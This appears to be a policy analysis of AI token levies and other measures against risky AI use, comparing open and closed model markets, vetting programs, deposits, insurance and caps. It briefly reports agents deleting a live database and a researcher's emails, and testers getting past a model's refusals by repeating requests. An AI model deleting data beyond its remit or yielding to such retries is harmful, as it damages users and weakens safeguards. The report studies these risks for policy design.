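Open-weight models process most of the tokens on some platforms but account for a much smaller share of spending. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured both shares on OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to many models. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, and heise online (2026) give figures from Vercel, which does the same. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports the open-weight share at Databricks, a data company whose figures cover thousands of businesses.

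| Platform | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Vercel | October 2026 | Over 70% | – |
| Databricks | July 2026 | 7.3% | – |
| Databricks | November 2026 | 30.9% | – |

Vercel's August figures imply that its customers paid nearly eight times as much for a closed token as for an open one.

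Use of closed models can grow even as open-weight models gain share. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, reports that weekly use on OpenRouter grew from 7.2 trillion tokens in late November 2025 to 210 trillion a year later. In one week in early December 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 alone handled 77.8 trillion tokens, while two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, together handled 17.3 trillion, more than twice the whole platform's weekly use a year earlier. Most of the open models' tokens must therefore be new to OpenRouter, though closed models might have handled some of that work if the open ones hadn't existed.

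Data from these platforms cover only part of the market. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls the available measurements of open-model use incredibly imprecise. The hosting company Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers have customized, while OpenRouter handles about 30 trillion a day on all models. Nagle and Yue add that use on private hardware is nearly impossible to measure. A government would therefore struggle to tell whether its levy had reduced AI use or moved it to places where it isn't measured.

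### How readily customers switch between closed and open models

Lisk estimated how customers move between models when prices change, using 27 weeks of OpenRouter data, from August 2025 to February 2026, on 53 models from 11 companies. Individual models' prices hardly changed, so Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers. The average prices of the resulting 20 products changed enough to study, partly because customers moved between models within a tier.

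Lisk used a nested-logit model, which sorts products into groups and allows customers to switch more readily within a group than between groups. The groups here are open and closed models. For each product and week,

ln *s* − ln *s*₀ = α ln *p* + σ ln *w* + controls + week effects,

where *s* is the product's share of the market, *p* is its price and *w* is its share of its own group. The share of the market outside OpenRouter, *s*₀, includes both people who use other suppliers and people who don't use AI. The controls are a quality score, whether the model is open, and whether it is the newest in its series. If σ is zero, the groups make no difference. As σ approaches one, customers almost never leave their group.

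Sellers can charge more for a popular product, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Lisk dealt with this by using only the part of each price, and of each product's share of its group, that was predictable from the number and quality of competing products. The estimates are −0.21 for α (standard error 0.04) and 0.78 for σ (standard error 0.05), which give an average own-price elasticity of 0.78, the figure used in earlier sections.

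A cross-elasticity is the percentage change in the use of one product when another's price rises by 1%. Lisk found an average of 0.126 for two products in the same group and 0.008 for two in different groups. Customers were about 15 times as responsive within a group as across groups (95% interval: 10 to 49).

The difference held in Lisk's main checks, which start from a ratio of 13.4. Assuming that OpenRouter handled two thirds of the market instead of half raised the own-price elasticity to 1.10 but barely changed the ratio, to 13.2. Using only weeks in which a product's list of models had not changed gave a ratio of 14.3. The model works less well if OpenRouter's share is smaller. At 40% the ratio rises to 52, and at a third the estimates stop making sense.

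The cross-elasticities apply to a change in one product's price, but a levy that exempted open models would raise the price of every closed model. In Lisk's equations, a 10% levy reduces closed use by 1.2% and increases open use by 0.8%. Open models start from a smaller base, so they gain only about 18% of the tokens that closed models lose. The other 82% leave OpenRouter, and the equations don't show whether those customers stop using AI or run a model at home. The 18% figure depends heavily on open models' existing share of tokens, which was 21% in Lisk's data. At the 70% share that Vercel reports for October 2026, the same equations give 41%.

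Nagle and Yue also found that customers were slow to leave closed models. From May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, even though they cost six times as much as open models. Open models scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The average time an open model took to match the best closed model on that test fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

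Some customers even chose closed models that cost more and scored lower than an available open one. Nagle and Yue calculate that moving those customers to the better open models would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved $24.8 billion across the market in 2025. The total is speculative, because OpenRouter handles less than 1% of that market and benchmarks don't measure much of what customers care about. Nagle and Yue suggest that the cost of switching, trust in a brand and distrust of foreign models all contribute, but they can't separate the effects. Whatever their reasons, customers who already pay six times as much for a closed model are unlikely to switch because a levy raises that to 6.6 times.

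Customers may have become more willing to switch since then. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel now have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. A firm that chooses a new model every few weeks has many chances to pick an untaxed one. But it may move to the same supplier's next model, as many Claude users did when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

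### Why attackers are more likely to move

Attackers have much more to gain than ordinary customers from escaping a supplier's supervision. A closed supplier can watch for suspicious requests, improve its filters, ban accounts and withdraw a model. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options once they publish a model's weights. Developers can still train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

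Many attackers have already moved to open models and illegal resellers. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers run programs that security testers built to let AI agents probe networks. The NCSC attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of these programs, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these programs, Artex. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that underground markets were selling altered models and AI hacking services.

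A token levy would not reach attackers who use their own hardware or stolen accounts. The NCSC doesn't say what share of attacks they account for, or whether attackers chose open models to save money or to avoid supervision. If they did so to save money, a levy on closed models would give attackers who still use those models another reason to leave, and suppliers would lose the chance to detect them.

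### When a levy increases harm

Suppose a levy reduces taxed use by *L* tokens, each of which would have done an average harm of *h*. A share *m* of these tokens moves to untaxed suppliers, where each does *r* times as much harm. The change in total harm is

−*Lh* + *mLrh* = *Lh*(*mr* − 1).

Harm therefore rises if *mr* is greater than one. If a quarter of the lost use moves, the levy increases harm only if outside use is more than four times as harmful. Lisk's equations give shares of 18% and 41%, for which the thresholds are 5.7 and 2.4 times.

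For accidents, *r* is probably close to one, because an agent that deletes the wrong files does the same damage wherever its model runs. For deliberate misuse, *r* could be much higher. If a closed supplier's safeguards stop 90% of harmful requests and the alternative has no safeguards, *r* is 10, and the levy increases total harm if more than a tenth of the use it drives away moves to the alternative. *r* can also be below one, because an attacker who needs the latest abilities may do less damage with a model four to seven months behind.

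A low average rate of leakage can be misleading, because the users who move may be the most dangerous ones. Suppose a levy drives away 1,000 units of ordinary use that do a cent of harm each, and 10 units of attacks that do $1 each. A tenth of the ordinary units move and stay as harmful as before. Eight of the attack units move and become ten times as harmful. Less than 11% of the lost use has moved, but total harm from these users has risen from $20 to $81. In this case, the formula's *r* must compare the average harm of the units that move, 75 cents after the move, with that of all the lost units, about 2 cents before the levy.

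The share *m* can exceed one because tokens from open-weight models are so cheap. AISI's runs of 100 million tokens cost about $85 each on Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker who switched could buy about 71 runs for the price of one. V4-Pro got less far into the simulated network, but on easier targets the extra attempts could more than make up for that.

The size of a levy affects how much harm it does more than it affects whether the levy backfires. A 10% levy does little damage if it moves only a few attackers to open-weight models or untaxed suppliers. A levy large enough to discourage determined attackers would also give them a strong reason to switch.

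### Exempting or taxing open-weight models

Governments could respond to leakage by exempting open-weight models, taxing the companies that run them, or taxing an input that every model needs, but each approach would miss some risky use.

| Measure | Main uses taxed | Main uses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Token levy that exempts open models (Cuban) | Closed commercial models | Open models, including those that companies host |
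| Levy on firms that deploy open models to cut workforce costs (H.R. 10044) | Replacement of employees | Crime, hobby use and other business use |
| Token levy on every domestic host | Hosted models, open and closed | Private hardware and foreign suppliers |
| Chip tax | Newly bought chips | Chips already sold and chips abroad |
| Cloud computing tax | Rented chips | Owned chips and foreign clouds |
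| Electricity tax on large data centers | Most hosted models | Home computers and foreign data centers |

Mark Cuban's exemption for open models would make leakage easier, because customers could avoid the levy by switching to an open model at the same host, without buying hardware or finding a foreign supplier. The levy would make GPT-6 Luna's input tokens six times as expensive but leave the price of an equally cheap open model unchanged. On Vercel in August, the exemption would have covered 56% of tokens but only 14% of spending, so it would have removed a much larger share of the base for a per-token levy than for a percentage levy on spending.

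A law that exempts open-source models would also have to define "open-source". Nagle and Yue explain that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires developers to publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Under that definition, the levy would still apply to many open-weight models. An exemption has advantages for safety, because AISI uses open weights in some of its own research and organizations can run open models without sending private data to a supplier.

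According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, H.R. 10044's rule for open models depends on why a company uses them. A firm would owe nothing for using an open model to write software it would never have hired anyone to write, even if its agents ran unsupervised for days. A firm that did replace employees could claim it had cut those jobs for other reasons.

Taxing every domestic host would keep most ordinary businesses within the system. This would involve more companies than a levy on the leading AI developers. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 inference providers in late 2025, up from 27 at the start of the year, with more than 20 of them offering some of the same models. But hosts already count tokens to bill their customers. The levy would need to be a fixed sum per token, because a 10% levy on a free service would raise nothing. Nemotron 3 Ultra's free version handled 4.6 trillion tokens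 in a week on OpenRouter.

A tax on chips would reach people who run models privately, but it wouldn't affect the marginal price of a token. A 10% tax on a $30,000 chip that runs for four years would add about 9 cents an hour, or 3% of a $3 hourly rent. Once a company owns the chip, the tax gives it no reason to stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. To reach a scammer who runs a model on a gaming card, the tax would have to cover gamers too, and it would still miss the cards people already own.

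A tax on renting AI chips rises with use, at least for customers who rent by the hour. A 10% tax would add $1.20 an hour to the cost of renting the four chips that run Nemotron 3 Ultra. It would remove much of the tax advantage of renting chips over buying tokens. But it would also apply to training and scientific computing, and the government would have to estimate a rent for companies such as Google that own their chips.

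An electricity tax rises with use even on owned hardware, but the amounts are small. H.R. 10102 would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour and exempt anything smaller than a one-megawatt data center. Without that exemption, the scammer would owe 42 cents for the 42 kilowatt-hours used to generate a million messages. Even at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax would be about $8. If an attacker used a stolen account, the account's owner would pay these taxes.

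## Charges and limits aimed at risky uses

A uniform levy charges harmless and harmful use alike. Governments and suppliers could instead target harmful use with higher rates for risky activities, deposits, insurance or outright limits. Each of these works only if someone can recognize dangerous use before it happens or establish afterwards who caused the damage.

### Higher rates for risky activities

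Suppliers already charge more for some long-running work. OpenAI doubles its input rate and adds 50% to its output rate when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The agent in the earlier example would reach that point after 126 steps. The surcharge shows that a supplier can bill by length, though it isn't a safety measure. An agent can easily avoid it by summarizing its work and starting again with a short prompt, and OpenAI doesn't apply it to people who use Codex through a ChatGPT account.

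A levy on long runs would have the same weakness. Suppose the government charged 10 cents for every step after the 100th. This would add $30 to the $47.94 token bill for a 400-step run on Claude Fable 5.2. A customer who split the job into four runs of 100 steps would owe no levy, yet the risk of a serious mistake would be the same. Counting each account's steps over a whole day would prevent this, but then 50 people sharing a company account would look like one agent on a long run. The supplier also can't easily tell whether a person is watching the run, since a customer could write a script that approves every step.

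An agent's access to sensitive systems indicates risk better than the length of its run does, but the supplier often can't see what the agent has access to. A command to delete a record looks the same whether the database is live or a test copy. The firm running the agent knows which it is, but would have a reason to call it a test copy if that lowered the bill. An auditor could check the permissions the firm had granted, which change less often than its prompts do.

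The supplier always knows which model it is running, so a surcharge on the most cyber-capable models would be easy to collect. Faivre and Cen argue for charging close to the source when a harm is hard to reverse, and give the example of frontier models released without safeguards. OpenAI's prices already resemble such a surcharge. In September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Cyber at $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, against $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the quickest successful attack on AISI's hardest simulated network cost about $50 in tokens, and quadrupling that to $200 would not deter many criminals.

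Suppliers could also add a surcharge to requests flagged by the automated classifiers that already look for misuse. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. With a $5 surcharge on each, honest users would pay about $50,000 in total and attackers $4,500. The surcharge would let wrongly flagged users continue, but also any attacker who expected to gain more than $5 from a request. Blocking the flagged requests would stop the 900 harmful ones, along with the 9,990 harmless ones.

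All these rates require someone to monitor what customers do, but suppliers of the strongest hosted models already do this. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days by default so it can check for misuse. It could apply the higher rate itself and tell the tax authority only how much it had collected, although the authority would then have to trust Anthropic's classifications.

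### Whether price or permission restricts the strongest models

Anthropic sells one model under two names at the same price, and the two differ only in what customers are permitted to do with them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model, and both start at $8 and $40 per million tokens. Anyone can buy Fable, but Anthropic sends most flagged cybersecurity queries to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5. Only customers Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos.

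The history of Mythos prices also suggests that price was not keeping attackers out. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 costs 68% less than Preview did. If price had been keeping attackers out, these cuts would have let many of them in. Access widened over the same period because Anthropic chose to admit more applicants. It began with a small group of organizations that maintain critical software, later added about 150 more, and now takes applications from security teams generally.

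The table compares access to these models in autumn 2026, with prices in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

| Access | Price | Who can get it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Any paying customer | Weaker models answer many cyber and biology queries |
| Mythos 5.2, Defense Access | From $8 / $40 | Approved individuals and organizations | Identity check, secure login |
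| Mythos 5.2, Red Team Access | From $8 / $40 | Approved organizations, up to 75 users | Background checks, proof of security work |
| Mythos 5.2, Specialized Access | From $8 / $40 | Approved organizations, up to 25 users | Review involving the US government |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | $4 / $20 | Approved individuals and organizations | Individuals need a physical security key |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Daybreak Red | $12.50 / $75 | Approved organizations | Authorized security testing only |

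Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individual applicants to show a government photo ID, and they may also have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, which attacks the company's systems to find their weaknesses, must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. It must also show evidence of its skill, such as testers' certifications or published research. The highest tier is for teams that test systems such as power grids and the networks banks use to transfer money.

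OpenAI's Daybreak program also relies on approval. Blue costs no more than ordinary use of GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI does not use price to restrict it. Red costs more, but OpenAI states that a purchase alone does not guarantee access, and GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval beyond Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must have a paid plan, prove their identity and be at least 18.

These conditions burden some users far more than others. An established security firm probably has the certificates and registrations already, while a criminal would have to forge or steal them. Vetting can therefore deter an attacker with a burden that honest customers barely notice, which a levy can't do because both pay the same price per token.

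Vetting still wrongly approves some users and hinders some legitimate ones. OpenAI had to remove some individual accounts from Blue after finding a fault in its verification process. Approved customers of both companies still have legitimate requests refused, and Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target. Thieves can also use approved accounts, so Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys for Defense Access on December 15.

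The limits of 75 and 25 users restrict how many people have access but not how much each person can do. An organization that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. But Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, so 25 people with the same underlying model could still do a great deal. Vetting, like a levy, doesn't affect people who run open-weight models themselves.

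### Deposits that operators lose if their agents do harm

A deposit avoids the need to classify uses in advance. The firm running an agent puts up money and gets it back unless the agent causes damage. The firm usually knows better than any regulator which permissions are dangerous and which steps need a human check, and the deposit gives it a reason to act on that knowledge.

Suppose an operator forfeits a $1,000 deposit when its agent makes a serious mistake and an arbiter correctly identifies it, which happens in half of these cases. If each step carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of such a mistake, the expected loss is $48 for a 100-step run and $165 for a 400-step run. A 10% levy on the same runs would be 61 cents and $4.79. Splitting the long run into four would not reduce the expected loss, because the operator would still forfeit its deposit for the same mistakes, but removing the agent's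 ability to delete records might. A careful operator would lose little more than the interest on the deposit, about $50 a year at 5%.

*Quantifying Trust* (2026) compares AI agents with building contractors, who buy performance bonds that pay out if they fail to finish the job. In its proposed system, a third party holds the customer's fee in escrow until the work passes an evaluation. For jobs that involve moving money, the provider can also post collateral and the customer can buy extra cover. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests deposits of computing time or inference credits, which an agent would forfeit if it broke its contract, but leaves the detailed design to later work.

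Establishing what happened is the hard part. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that an agent's own account isn't sufficient evidence. It proposes that providers promise their agents won't violate particular policies, and that a program on a public ledger pay out of the providers' deposits when someone verifies a violation. The paper's examples of harm include a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and an OpenClaw agent that deleted a Meta researcher's emails. A rule against deleting files is fairly easy to check, but a rule against giving harmful advice would be much harder to write, let alone verify.

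*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) covers only actions for which the parties can agree beforehand on which resources the agent may touch, how to undo the damage, which remaining losses will be compensated, how much to pay and how large the bond must be. Deleting a file that has a backup could qualify, but leaking someone's medical records probably couldn't, because nobody can undo the leak or easily put a price on the harm.

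A deposit large enough to cover the possible damage would also be too expensive for many small firms. An agent that could do $1 million of damage would need a $1 million deposit, which costs $50,000 a year at 5% interest. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes limiting an operator's liability to its bond only while the agent stays within an authorized scope. This gives firms a reason to join, but a firm that posted a $10,000 bond for the same agent would have no financial reason to prevent the other $990,000 of damage within that scope.

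In *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), Bornstein and Bedi suggest that AI companies pay a deposit before releasing a model and get it back with interest after a set period if the model has caused no safety problems. They cite Michigan's bottle deposits, which led people to return 95% of bottles within a year. But harm from a model is harder to verify than a returned bottle, and a company has every reason to argue that its model didn't cause a particular cyberattack. Deposits also do little to stop people who intend harm, since they can avoid registering or accept losing the deposit.

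### Liability and insurance premiums

If courts make a firm pay for the damage its agents do, the firm has a reason to prevent it without any tax. But this incentive works only up to the value of what the firm owns. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $10,000 a year, but the firm can't lose more than its $1 million, so its expected loss is $100. It would not spend $3,000 on a safeguard that halved the risk.

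Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer covering the full $100 million would charge at least $10,000 a year, and should charge about $5,000 less if the company has the safeguard, which would make the safeguard well worth buying. The premium would put a price on risk, and the insurer would lose money if it got that price wrong. To set the price accurately, the insurer must know how the company uses its agents and how often similar agents cause damage.

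*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that most risk from AI agents falls under existing cyber and liability policies that don't mention it or charge for it. In the surveys it cites, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risks adequately, but only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents. A company that gives its agent access to everything may therefore pay the same premium as one that doesn't use agents.

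Insurers usually handle a new risk by offering limited cover and expanding it as claims data accumulate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that this won't work for AI, because the technology changes faster than the data accumulate. But it predicts that large companies could buy billions of dollars of cover for agents by 2030 if insurers cooperate to make agents easier to insure. In one survey, more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for the risks of frontier AI.

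*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a way to estimate losses when insurers have few claims to learn from, using records of what agents do, where firms deploy them and how much the firms' customers could lose. Insurers could then also learn from near misses, such as an agent that tried to delete a live database but lacked permission.

Such records should help most with frequent, modest accidents. With 1,000 companies like the one above, the insurer would expect one $100 million loss every ten years, and would need decades to tell whether the true risk was one in 10,000 or one in 5,000. Many companies also use the same few models, so one flaw could cause losses at all of them at once. If 1,000 policies of $100 million paid out together, insurers would owe $100 billion. The government could promise to cover losses that large, as some legal scholars have proposed, but the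 premium would then leave out the worst outcomes. Insurers also don't sell cybercriminals policies that cover the consequences of their attacks.

### When a limit works better than a price

The economist Martin Weitzman compared charges with caps in a 1974 paper, *Prices vs. Quantities*. A charge fixes what people pay and lets the amount of use vary, while a cap fixes the amount and lets its value to users vary. Either could achieve the same result if the government knew exactly what each use was worth. Since it doesn't, it should choose the one that would do less damage if set at the wrong level.

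Suppose the first unit of agent use is worth more than it costs, by $20 if demand is weak or $40 if demand is strong, and each further unit is worth 20 cents less than the one before. Weak and strong demand are equally likely, and the government must set its policy before it knows which will occur. The table gives the best charge and the best cap for two kinds of harm. The loss is how far society falls short of the best possible result.

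| Harm | Best charge | Average loss | Best cap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 from every unit | $10 | $0 | 150 units | $125 |
| None up to 120 units, then $100 from each | $16 | $320 | 120 units | $0 |

If each unit does $10 of harm, a $10 charge is right whether demand is weak or strong, because people buy only the units that are worth at least $10 to them. In this example, they buy 50 units when demand is weak and 150 when it is strong. A cap of 150 units works only when demand is strong. When demand is weak, people use 100 units without reaching the cap, and the last 50 do more harm than they are worth.

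The second kind of harm reverses the result. The charge has to be $16 to keep use from exceeding 120 units when demand is strong, but the same charge cuts harmless use from 100 units to 20 when demand is weak. A cap of 120 units also prevents the disaster, without reducing use when demand is weak.

Weitzman's general result, for harms and values that change in straight lines, is that the advantage of a charge over a cap is

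σ²(*b* − *h*) / 2*b*².

Here *b* is how fast the value of another unit falls as use grows, *h* is how fast the harm from another unit rises, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about what use is worth. A charge is better than a cap when *b* is larger than *h*, and worse when *h* is larger. The choice matters more when the government is more uncertain.

Spam suits a charge, because the millionth message does about as much harm as the first. Cyberattacks might suit a cap if defenders can handle only a certain number at once before being overwhelmed. But severity alone doesn't favor a cap. If each run of a dangerous agent carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of a $1 billion disaster, the expected harm would be $1,000 a run, whether people made ten runs or 10,000. On Weitzman's reasoning, a $1,000 charge would work better than a cap in that case. Uncertainty about the odds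 doesn't change this, since the government would need the same estimate to set a cap.

A better reason to limit the strongest models is that their value and their danger tend to rise together. When a new model can break into networks that the previous one couldn't, more people want to use it and each use becomes riskier. Under a fixed charge, use would grow when it should shrink. A limit keeps use down until someone relaxes it, as Anthropic has done with Mythos.

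### Tradable limits on computation

A government that capped computation could let companies trade their allowances, so that computation went to those who valued it most. Bornstein and Bedi propose a system like this for inference, modeled on markets for carbon emissions, to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Each year, large AI companies would receive free allowances of electrical power for running their models. They could sell or save what they didn't use, and would pay heavy penalties for using more than they held.

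The allowance for company *i* would be

*A*ᵢ = *O*ᵢ × *B* × *C*ᵢ,

where *O*ᵢ is how much computation the company does, *B* is a benchmark for the power each calculation should take, and *C*ᵢ is an adjustment that can reward clean energy or penalize violations. If a company exactly meets the benchmark and *C*ᵢ is one, its allowance covers all the computation it does. If its use doubles, so does its allowance once the records catch up. This encourages efficiency without driving companies abroad, but it doesn't cap the total, so it would not give a government the protection that Weitzman's argument requires.

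Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would do less computation under their system. They assume that *x* calculations cost a company *ax* and leave its model with errors worth *x*^(−*k*), so that more computation helps but with diminishing returns. If allowances trade at a price *b* per calculation, the company chooses

*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01, it does 10 units of computation when *b* is zero and about 7.1 when *b* is 0.01, a fall of 29%. A tax of 0.01 per calculation would have the same effect. The number of allowances doesn't appear in the formula because the proof takes their price as given. In a real market, if the government handed out more allowances than companies needed, the price and the effect would both fall toward zero.

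A trading scheme meant for safety would need a fixed total of allowances, and they would need to cover something more dangerous than computation in general. A cap on all inference would restrict homework help as well as cyberattacks. Trading would make this worse, because attackers who expected to make $1 million could outbid students for allowances. The government could instead cap hours of unattended agent work on critical systems, but identifying those hours would be as difficult as it would be if the government charged higher rates for them. Vetting also limits quantity, without giving approval to the highest bidder.

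### What the revenue could pay for

A levy could pay for far more AI oversight than the US government now funds. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 budget year. Up to $10 million of that was for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. Mark Cuban expects his token levy to raise $10 billion a year, a thousand times that $10 million. If an inspector costs $250,000 a year, including salary, equipment and office space, 1% of the levy's revenue would pay for 400 inspectors.

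A government could also spend the revenue on defensive security. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, which many companies and governments depend on, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Another 1% of Cuban's revenue would pay for nearly three such funds every year. Fixing a flaw protects people from every attacker who might have used it, including those who run open-weight models at home and never pay the levy.

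Charging an industry to pay for its own oversight has precedents. American tobacco companies pay fees that help fund their regulation by the Food and Drug Administration, and California spends part of its tobacco tax on programs that discourage children from smoking. Faivre and Cen think a dedicated tax would be steadier than annual budgets, which depend on changing political priorities. It might also be easier to pass, because the Senate can approve some tax bills by a simple majority, without the 60 votes other bills would need to overcome a filibuster.

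However, Congress could pay for inspectors out of any tax, and the AI revenue would be guaranteed to go to them only if Congress reserved it by law. Even then, lawmakers might cut the agencies' existing budgets by the same amount. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may treat a tax as a fee to pay instead of a reason to change their behavior. That would defeat a levy meant to discourage risky use, but not one meant to pay for inspectors.
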